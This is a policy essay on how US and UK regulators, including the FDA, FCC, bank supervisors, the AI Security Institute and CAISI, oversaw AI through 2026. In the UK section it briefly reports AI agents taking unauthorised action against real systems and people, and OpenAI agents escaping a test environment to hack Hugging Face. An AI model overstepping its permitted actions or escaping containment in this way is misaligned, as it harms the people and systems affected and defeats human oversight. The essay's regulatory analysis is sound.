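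On August 18, 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026) describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether its existing legal powers would be enough. Lenz (2026) suggests in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the proposals for review before sale fit the current process, while those for monitoring after sale may need new authority.

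The paper proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Because nobody can test every question a patient might ask, the FDA suggests assessing these devices partly as medical schools assess doctors, with exams followed by supervised practice. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if it monitored devices more closely afterwards. It has suggested this before, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do it.

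According to Covington, the FDA acknowledges in the paper that some generative AI in health care may fall outside its oversight but doesn't explain which features would make a product a device. Some lawyers also question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, because states license doctors and the FDA has no power over the practice of medicine.

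The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they gave conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the FDA should not treat software as a device if it falls outside the legal definition. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices because those companies are best able to evaluate them.

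### How much the FDA's record proves

Supporters of sector regulators have a stronger case here than with OSHA, EPA or NHTSA. The FDA identified a new problem with AI, developed a solution and began using it within two years. Its reviewers also caught errors that a general AI office could easily have missed, such as the change in the lung guidelines. The EU's AI Act now has a similar exemption for changes that a company defines in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the FDA's plans as the most developed example.

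| | Devices that change after sale | Generative AI in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Problem known | By April 2019 | By November 2024 |
| FDA's first public step | Discussion paper, April 2019 | Advisory committee, November 2024 |
| Binding measure | Statute, December 2022 | None |
| Later steps | Final guidance, December 2024; reissued August 2025 | Discussion paper, August 2026 |
| FDA power over the AI's developer | Yes, if it makes the device | Only if it also sells a device |

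The FDA's success is partly due to its powers, however. In 1976, Congress required review of medical devices before sale, and few other sector regulators have a similar power. OSHA does not approve machines before employers install them, and NHTSA does not approve cars. An agency without that power could copy the FDA's guidance but would have no premarket review to attach a change plan to.

The plans also depend on the company controlling its own model. Imvaria could list its future changes because it would make them itself. A company that builds a device on another developer's chatbot model cannot promise how that developer will change the model. In the discussion paper, the FDA says it would keep evaluating the finished device and asks how device makers could detect changes to the underlying model, perhaps through contracts or technical controls. A device maker could avoid the problem by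 running its own copy of an open-weight model, but it would then have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

The FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. A file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). If a developer did not submit a file, the FDA could turn down devices that rely on its model, but the developer could still offer the same model to patients as a general assistant.

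If the FDA takes as long with generative AI as it did with change control plans, its final guidance will come out in April 2032, 68 months after the discussion paper. It may authorize the first generative AI devices years earlier, as it did with the first change control plans. That would help patients whose doctors use those devices, but people who ask a general chatbot about their symptoms would still be using a product the FDA has not reviewed.

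## Acting without a new rule: AI robocalls and bank supervision

The FDA had to work out how to review a new kind of product. Many agencies have an easier task because older laws, such as the bans on job discrimination and deceptive business practices, already cover what people do with AI. In *No new acronyms required*, Clearwater, a lawyer at Dentons, argues that existing laws on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and cybersecurity are enough to govern most uses of AI. Clearwater draws on Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge who argued in the 1990s that the internet no more needed its own body of law than horses did. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied to Easterbrook that some technologies do call for targeted changes.

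If Clearwater is right, the years OSHA and EPA spent on their rules matter much less, because an agency would only have to announce how existing law applies and then enforce it. The FCC, which regulates the phone network, and the bank regulators have both tried this with AI.

### A ruling in 18 days

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to stay home. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording, which a magician made with voice-cloning software.

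On January 31 the FCC's chairwoman proposed using the agency's existing authority against such calls, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. The commissioners agreed unanimously, and their decision took effect when they released it on February 8, which was 18 days after the fake call.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans calling homes with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person has consented or an exemption applies (quoted in Bagg, Fowler and Kim, 2024, *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling Prohibiting the Use of AI-Generated Voice in Robocalls*). The FCC issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what an existing law means, that a cloned voice is artificial under the act.

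Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on November 15, 2023. Even counted from that first public step, the ruling took 85 days, whereas NHTSA's rear-view camera rule took 61 months.

*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that robocalls with AI voices are still legal if the caller meets the conditions for any other artificial voice. The FCC (2024) therefore overstated the change when it announced in a press release that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal. It also announced that it had given state attorneys general new tools against voice-cloning scams. People who receive unlawful calls can also sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

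The FCC punished the New Hampshire calls under other rules. Even before the ruling, it had sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company that originated them, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024). That August, Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the phone network, agreed to pay $1 million for wrongly vouching for their caller ID. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number they came from. The FCC could have imposed both penalties even if Kramer had hired a human impressionist instead of using AI, which supports Clearwater's view. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

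In August 2024 the FCC also proposed a rule that went beyond what the 1991 act clearly required. It would define AI-generated calls and make callers disclose their use of AI, both when asking for consent and at the start of each call. The agency could extend an existing duty to AI in days, but a new duty had to go through notice and comment, which is slower. The presidency changed hands in January 2025, and the FCC had not issued a final rule by the end of that year.

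### A ruling that no longer binds trial judges

Many federal trial judges used to treat FCC rulings on the 1991 act as binding. The Hobbs Act requires challenges to FCC orders to be filed in an appeals court within 60 days, so these judges concluded that nobody could dispute an order later in an ordinary lawsuit.

The Supreme Court rejected this view on June 20, 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. McLaughlin, a clinic, had sued McKesson, a health care company, for faxing it advertisements without permission. During the case, the FCC ruled that the 1991 act did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge followed that ruling, which eliminated most of McLaughlin's claim. By six votes to three, the justices held that trial judges in such lawsuits must interpret the act themselves, giving the agency's reading appropriate respect without being bound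 by it. The decision extended the logic of *Loper Bright* to rulings that nobody had challenged in time.

A telemarketer sued over a cloned voice can now argue that the FCC got the law wrong, and the judge has to consider the argument. It will probably fail, since "artificial voice" describes a cloned voice about as well as any wording from 1991 could. A bolder reading, such as one declaring that a company selling voice-cloning software "initiates" the calls its customers make, would be more vulnerable to challenge. Trial judges could disagree about it for years, and callers and software companies would not know what the law required until an appeals court or the Supreme Court settled the question.

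### Guidance that worked like a rule

Bank regulators rely on guidance much more than the FCC does. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. A bank that used a model to predict which borrowers would default was supposed to list it in an inventory, have someone other than its builders test it, and compare its predictions with what borrowers did.

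Bank examiners gave this guidance force because they can inspect a bank's files and question its staff. If they find a serious weakness, they can issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a confidential notice of a problem they expect the bank to correct. A bank that doesn't correct it risks a formal order or a fine for an "unsafe or unsound practice". The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, says these informal notices often operate as mandates in practice.

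This gives bank regulators an unusual advantage. Examiners can ask about a new kind of model on their next visit, and teams of examiners work at the largest banks all year. But banks get no chance to comment on what the examiners expect, and they can rarely challenge a confidential notice in court.

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The basic advice on testing and monitoring is similar, but the new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners may no longer criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of a model breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

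The agencies also left generative AI and AI agents out of the new guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does apply to older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications.

Banks still have to manage a chatbot's risks under the general expectations that apply to everything they do, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said it and the other two agencies planned to ask the public about generative AI "in the near future".

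### What regulators did about Claude Mythos

The heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned bank executives in person about generative AI ten days before the agencies left it out of their guidance. Anthropic had found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover flaws in widely used software faster than any existing tool. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave selected companies access so they could repair their systems.

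On April 7, the day Anthropic announced this program, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders at the Treasury, sooner than any new rule could have reached the banks. The two officials wanted to make sure banks were taking precautions against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

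Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, complains in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* that the meeting produced no written record or public statement. If hackers later broke into one of the banks, its shareholders could claim that the directors had ignored a warning, and nobody could prove what the warning was. Shah wants regulators to give participants a confidential written summary after such meetings. Banks whose executives weren't invited would still have to learn of the danger some other way.

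European and Canadian regulators made their advice public:

- On May 15 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement in the UK, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). The FCA's text warns that frontier models already exceed what a skilled human practitioner could do in cyber operations, at greater speed and lower cost.
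- By the end of May the European Central Bank (ECB) had told banks to fix flaws in their technology faster. US regulators had not yet set any formal expectations, Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, noted.
- In July Canada's banking regulator warned the largest institutions that advanced models could leave them less time to find and repair weaknesses, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

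US bank regulators worked mostly through their examiners, who by June 12 had begun asking about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). By October the Federal Reserve and two other regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed models and could control their AI agents (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount*, 2026).

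That month the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

The OCC addressed generative AI and agents in a framework for examiners on November 4, nearly seven months after leaving them out of its guidance. The framework is more practical than April's broad principles. For example, the OCC (2026) points out that a simple program authorized to make payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The agency calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, and intends to update the framework regularly. But the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

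Banks still had binding duties in the meantime. For instance, a rule that the three agencies finalized in 2021 requires banks to notify regulators of serious cyber incidents. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have usable tools. He is right that they can do a lot through questions and private criticism. State attorneys general want Congress to go further. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their request with the federal agencies' choice to keep AI agents outside their guidance.

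### Easy to make and easy to undo

The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, longer than many rules, because successive administrations were content to keep it. But the agencies did not need notice and comment to replace it in April 2026. On the same day, the OCC rescinded its model risk handbook for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The FCC could likewise replace its ruling on AI voices with another ruling.

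Regulators can also reverse enforcement actions. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of helping its customers produce fake product reviews. That December it issued a consent order, a binding settlement, barring Rytr from selling a review-writing service. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Companies that had dropped similar features because of the case could bring them back.

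A proposed rule also offers no protection if the agency doesn't finish it. On July 26, 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that used AI or other predictive software with investors. The SEC wanted to stop them from using the technology to steer customers for the firm's benefit and at the customers' expense, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). For example, a trading app that earns money on every trade might learn which messages make a customer trade more often. Critics objected that the rule defined the technology so broadly that it could include a spreadsheet.

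The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, together with 13 others. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), it would have to publish a new proposal before acting on the subject again. The agency had 18 months between its proposal and the change of president. OSHA takes an average of 39 months to go from proposal to final rule. At that pace, an agency has to propose a rule in the first year of a presidential term to finish it before the term ends.

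If the SEC had finished its rule, the next commission would have needed a new round of notice and comment to repeal it, and a court could have reviewed the reasons for the repeal. Agencies can issue guidance and rulings within days, but these depend on continued support from the agency's leaders. A finished rule protects people even when those leaders lose interest, although they can still decline to enforce it.

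Bank regulators recently used a binding rule, the durable method, to limit their own examiners. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule that gave "unsafe or unsound practice" its first binding definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Under the definition, a practice must depart from accepted standards of prudence and have caused, or be likely to cause, serious financial harm, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule also set a standard for Matters Requiring Attention, and the OCC told examiners to tailor these notices to financial risk. The Federal Reserve adopted comparable limits through guidance.

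The rule took effect on November 2, two days before the OCC published its AI framework. An examiner who now finds that a bank has given an AI agent too much access to its payment system may struggle to show likely financial harm before anything has gone wrong. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop the rule's limits on examiners for this reason, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Comptroller Jonathan Gould argues that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation" (OCC (2026)). His complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but a bank's tests and access controls may be the only evidence an examiner has about a new AI system before an accident.

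A future administration could rewrite the AI framework in a day, but it would need to go through notice and comment to remove the limits on examiners at the OCC and the FDIC. That process took the two agencies about ten months from proposal to final rule.

### Why these tools mostly reach deployers

Old laws usually govern an activity, such as making a call, lending money or advising an investor. The deployer carries out that activity, while the developer supplies the tool. In the New Hampshire case, researchers traced the fake voice to software from ElevenLabs, which suspended the account involved. The FCC penalized the man who ordered the calls and the company that carried them.

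| | AI voices in robocalls | Generative AI in banks | AI that steers investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard known | By November 2023 | By April 2026, for AI attacks on bank software | By July 2023 |
| Authority's first known step | Inquiry, November 2023 | Private meeting, April 2026 | Proposed rule, July 2023 |
| Binding measure | Ruling, February 2024 | None specific to AI | None |
| What changed later | Trial judges no longer bound by the ruling, June 2025 | Limits on examiners, November 2026 | Proposal withdrawn, June 2025 |
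| Power over the AI's developer | Only if it makes the calls | Mostly indirect, through banks | Only if it is also a broker or adviser |

Clearwater expects this pattern to continue because governments want developers to keep moving quickly. He thinks responsibility shifts to the organizations that decide how to use AI. That shift does not address faults in the model itself, which a bank cannot repair.

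Bank regulators have gone further than most in trying to extend their oversight to suppliers. They expect a bank to understand and monitor the models it buys, and on September 11, 2026, they proposed new guidance on managing outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). A large bank can write testing and notice requirements into its contract, but a small one usually has to accept the developer's terms. The April guidance acknowledges that a bank may never receive a supplier's code, data or methods.

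Under a 1962 law, federal bank regulators can examine outside companies that do bookkeeping and similar work for banks. They might be able to examine a developer whose model does such work, but only for the service it provides to banks.

The FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers developers as well as deployers, so the agency can punish a developer for lying about its own model. It is harder to hold a company responsible for what its customers do with a tool, and the FTC abandoned that theory of liability when it set aside the Rytr order.

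None of the bank regulators could have kept Mythos off the market. The Commerce Department handles export controls on models, and Anthropic itself decided in April to restrict access. Regulators could warn the banks that day because Anthropic had already briefed federal officials on what the model could do.

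## The United Kingdom: sector regulators by design

In the United States, sector agencies regulate AI largely because Congress has not chosen anything else. The UK government chose to rely on its existing regulators, published its reasons and has kept the arrangement through a change of governing party. UK regulators have to consult before they write rules, but they do not face the White House reviews or strict court tests that slowed OSHA and EPA. If they are still slow on general-purpose AI, American-style ossification cannot be the reason.

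### The government's case

On March 29, 2023, the Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers argued that regulators already understood the risks in their own fields, and that a new regulator for all AI would introduce "complexity and confusion". They also wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot that answers questions for an online clothing shop needs less oversight than a similar one that helps diagnose patients, so a single rule for chatbots would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Ministers also feared that an early law would burden businesses and make it harder to respond to later advances.

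In place of a law, they gave regulators five principles to apply:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable.
- Organizations should be open about how they use AI and, where it matters, able to explain its decisions.
- AI should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.
- Someone should be clearly answerable for each system.
- People should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

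No regulator had a legal duty to follow the government's AI principles, and some told ministers that they lacked the legal basis even to consider them. The government expected to add a duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, unless monitoring showed that it was unnecessary. Parliament has not created this duty, which would have been mild because a regulator could have considered a principle and decided to do nothing.

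The government admitted that large language models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", although a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. It still thought specific action premature, but it suggested one possible measure, a statutory duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

The same White Paper identified a gap in the law on self-driving vehicles, because the existing system licensed human drivers. Parliament filled that gap 14 months later with the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, although the official law reform bodies had been working on the subject since 2018. The UK can legislate for a new technology reasonably fast when a government wants to, but the gap for language models was still open in December 2026, 44 months after the White Paper.

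### Ten million pounds

The government had found that many regulators lacked technical expertise in AI and knowledge of how several sets of rules could apply to the same use. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to improve their skills and asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

The law firm HSF Kramer noted at the time that many of these bodies were already short of resources and had only general advice from the government. It called even the plan from Ofcom, the communications regulator, "fairly generic", though Ofcom employs AI experts. The firm also warned that courts might defer less to a regulator ruling on a technology it knew little about. Wired-Gov reported that in May 2024 the House of Commons science committee judged the regulators' resources inadequate compared with leading AI developers' UK revenues alone. The year before, the government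 had started its own taskforce on advanced models with £100 million, ten times what it gave all the regulators for AI skills.

### What three regulators did

After taking office in July 2024, Labour kept the sector approach but changed its emphasis. The Conservatives had expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, but Labour's action plan of January 2025 encouraged them to promote the technology, according to *AI regulation in the UK*, a review of the regulators' record up to early 2026 by the law firm Bird & Bird.

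The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets, confirmed in September 2025 that it would write no special rules for AI. It relies on its existing rules, which make named senior managers answerable for their part of the firm, including for AI bought from a supplier. Its chief executive told firms that it would "not come after you every time something goes wrong" and would worry only about egregious failures that they left uncorrected. The FCA also began a scheme to help firms test AI under real conditions. By early 2026 it had taken no enforcement action over AI. This may be because firms behaved well, but a regulator that announces its tolerance in advance will also hear of fewer problems.

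The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Nearly every other regulator's field involves personal data, and the ICO can act against a developer that uses such data to train a model. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photos of faces from the internet for a search tool used by police, about £7.5 million. A tribunal canceled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. A higher tribunal sided with the ICO in October 2025, but Clearview got permission to appeal again that December, so more than three years after the fine the courts were still deciding whether the ICO had power over the company.

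The ICO moved faster with a deployer, Snap, which launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, in early 2023. That October the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children, and it closed the case in May 2024 after Snap redid the assessment. The ICO also persuaded makers of recruitment software to accept about 300 recommendations after voluntary audits. Some of the audited tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics. Several makers had wrongly described themselves as mere processors of data for their customers, which pushed legal responsibility onto employers.

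The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published a roadmap for AI medical devices in 2022, a policy paper in April 2024 and the results of trials with real products. By early 2026 the device regulations, which date from 2002, still had no binding update for AI. A national commission was collecting evidence on what the rules should be. The MHRA had agreed principles for predetermined change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada, but it was still writing its guidance on them more than a year after the FDA finished its own.

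| | FCA | ICO | MHRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early public step on AI | Discussion paper with the Bank of England, October 2022 | Guidance on explaining AI decisions, by 2021 | Roadmap, 2022 |
| Existing binding law | Rules on senior managers | Data protection law | Medical device regulations, 2002 |
| New binding measure for AI by early 2026 | None; code of practice planned with the ICO | None; code of practice planned | None |
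| Power over the AI's developer | Mostly indirect, through financial firms | Yes, if it uses personal data | Only if its product has a medical purpose |

Two other regulators took formal action. Ofcom fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages, and it opened an investigation into the Grok chatbot on X. Both actions relied on the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023. The Competition and Markets Authority examined five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, and concluded in four that it had no jurisdiction. It took 15 months to reach that conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. The reviews concerned market power, so the authority could not have used them to judge whether a model was safe even if it had found jurisdiction.

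### A forum without powers

Four of these regulators (the FCA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority) coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which describes itself as voluntary (DRCF, 2026). The MHRA is not a member.

In October 2025 the forum began consulting companies about AI agents. On April 10, 2026, it published eight takeaways (DRCF, 2026). The first, "Speed is outpacing assurance", was that agents act and change far faster than existing governance processes can review them. One suggested remedy was to release new abilities in stages and monitor them in use.

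The warning summarised what the forum had learned from companies, and it concerned their internal checks as much as public oversight. It was not an official finding that the law has failed. But the companies that took part include sellers of AI agents, so the warning is hard to dismiss as regulators asking for bigger budgets. The companies also wanted common standards from the regulators and clearer rules on who is liable when one company's agent works inside another's systems.

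The forum cannot require staged release or live monitoring. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a fuller study published ten days earlier, says readers should not take it as an indication of any member's policy. In June the forum asked for views again, this time on consumers and AI. Its *Call for Input* (2026) says the responses may inform events in 2027.

### The AI Security Institute

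The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests advanced models before and after release for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models for testing. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that six months later the institute had been unable to get access to some of them. The science committee wanted the government to name the companies that refused.

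The institute's position then improved. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In July 2026 the institute published an account of 19 events, in ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. But it still has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to models has been under threat. By October it was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This wording suggests that its access may now depend partly on the US government.

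The UK looks like a hybrid, in which the institute tests models and regulators oversee their uses. In the earlier example of a model update that garbled patients' notes, job applications and loan explanations, the MHRA could examine the hospital's product if it counts as a medical device, the ICO could examine the employer's rankings, and the FCA could examine the bank. The institute could test the model itself if the developer agreed, though its work concentrates on security and it might not check how well the model reads second-language English. If it found the fault, it could advise the developer to fix it. Neither the institute nor any of the three regulators could order the developer to withdraw the update simply because it was a worse model.

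The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, that "AISI is not a regulator". It added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The UK therefore has the technical part of a hybrid design but not the legal part.

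Keeping the institute without legal powers has some advantages. It started work within months because it needed no new law or rules, and developers may show more to a tester that cannot punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position, keeping the UK in touch with American and Chinese developments as calls for regulation grow. But cooperation matters most when a test goes badly and delaying a release would be expensive, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to stop cooperating. A separate body with legal powers could take over at that point, and the institute could remain a tester.

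### The law that did not come

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and it made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had still not introduced such a law in October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power.

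In February 2024, a House of Lords committee recommended giving some regulators investigatory and sanctioning powers, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. In a debate on June 4, 2026, a member of the Lords complained that the government was legislating across sectors on cybersecurity but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Events that summer made the hesitation harder to defend. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On September 4, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, after a 14-month inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has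 members from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report found that the law on AI was "patchy and confused", that no single body coordinated AI regulation, and that developers were too free to pass liability to less powerful deployers. The committee wanted an AI bill and a new regulator to oversee the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

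The government answered in October by offering to strengthen an existing proposal, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and to consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers then proposed a clause with wide powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the UK will have used a cybersecurity law to bypass its own sector model. The powers did not exist when the business committee published its report in November. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks of safety claims and any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

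The UK government struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). By December it had decided to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter (2026), *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

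Reynolds has a point, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and could release a model in Britain last or not at all. His argument is strongest against a UK licence that requires changes to the model, and much weaker against a duty to report incidents or let the institute test a model, because several developers already allow such testing voluntarily and the extra cost would be small.

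### Twenty jurisdictions on the same road

Like the UK, many governments have difficulty overseeing models that foreign companies build. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. They read the laws, guidance and strategies in force or proposed at the end of July 2026 and recorded every provision on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

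Relying on existing bodies was the norm, and four in five of the bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. The EU's single law also allows this approach. Ireland, for example, divides enforcement among its existing regulators. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressed at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions addressed all four subjects, and only five of those had more than one provision on each.

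Regulators that apply old mandates to AI keep regulating the companies they already supervised for other reasons. Reporting duties, for example, fall on banks, platforms and other supervised companies, and seldom on model developers. Prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so regulators have to wait for harm before enforcing them. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all evaluation bodies, including the AI Security Institute, also lack the power to act on their findings.

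Counting provisions gives a vague sentence in a strategy the same weight as a detailed duty, and does not show whether people are safer where more provisions are binding. Schwab and colleagues also describe the opposing view of the analyst Anton Leicht, that countries without a frontier developer cannot constrain one and should concentrate on how people use the models. The British position in 2023 was close to this.

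They conclude that a country can close many of its own gaps before governments agree on which capabilities to prohibit. They discuss one argument that this might do a country less harm than ministers fear, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra risk assessments and disclosures only for the countries that require them. If so, the UK could require safety evidence and incident reports without giving developers much reason to stay away. It would be harder to win support for a power to halt a model's release, so it is easier to understand why the government wants allies on that.

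## Frontier models in the United States in 2026: testing, an executive order and export controls

In the spring of 2026 the United States had a similar problem to the United Kingdom. A government office tested frontier models, but no agency had clear power to stop a developer from releasing one. Officials worried most about the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, a risk that affects every sector but that no sector regulator is responsible for. Between May and October the federal government took six main steps, only one of which legally bound a developer.

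| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | Binding on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Testing agreements with three developers | Agreement | No |
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | The President's general authority | No |
| June 12 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes, until June 30 |
| June 26 | Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Government request | No |
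| August 1 | Framework for reviewing models before release | Executive Order 14409 | No |
| October 4 | Task force on AI | Presidential announcement | No |

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release.

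NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the models are capable of without them. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never used. Anthropic and OpenAI have had partnerships with CAISI since 2024, and these continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

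CAISI needed no statute or rulemaking to sign these agreements. But NIST's announcement mentions only "voluntary product improvements". It does not describe any duty to wait for test results before releasing a model, or any power to delay a model that tests badly.

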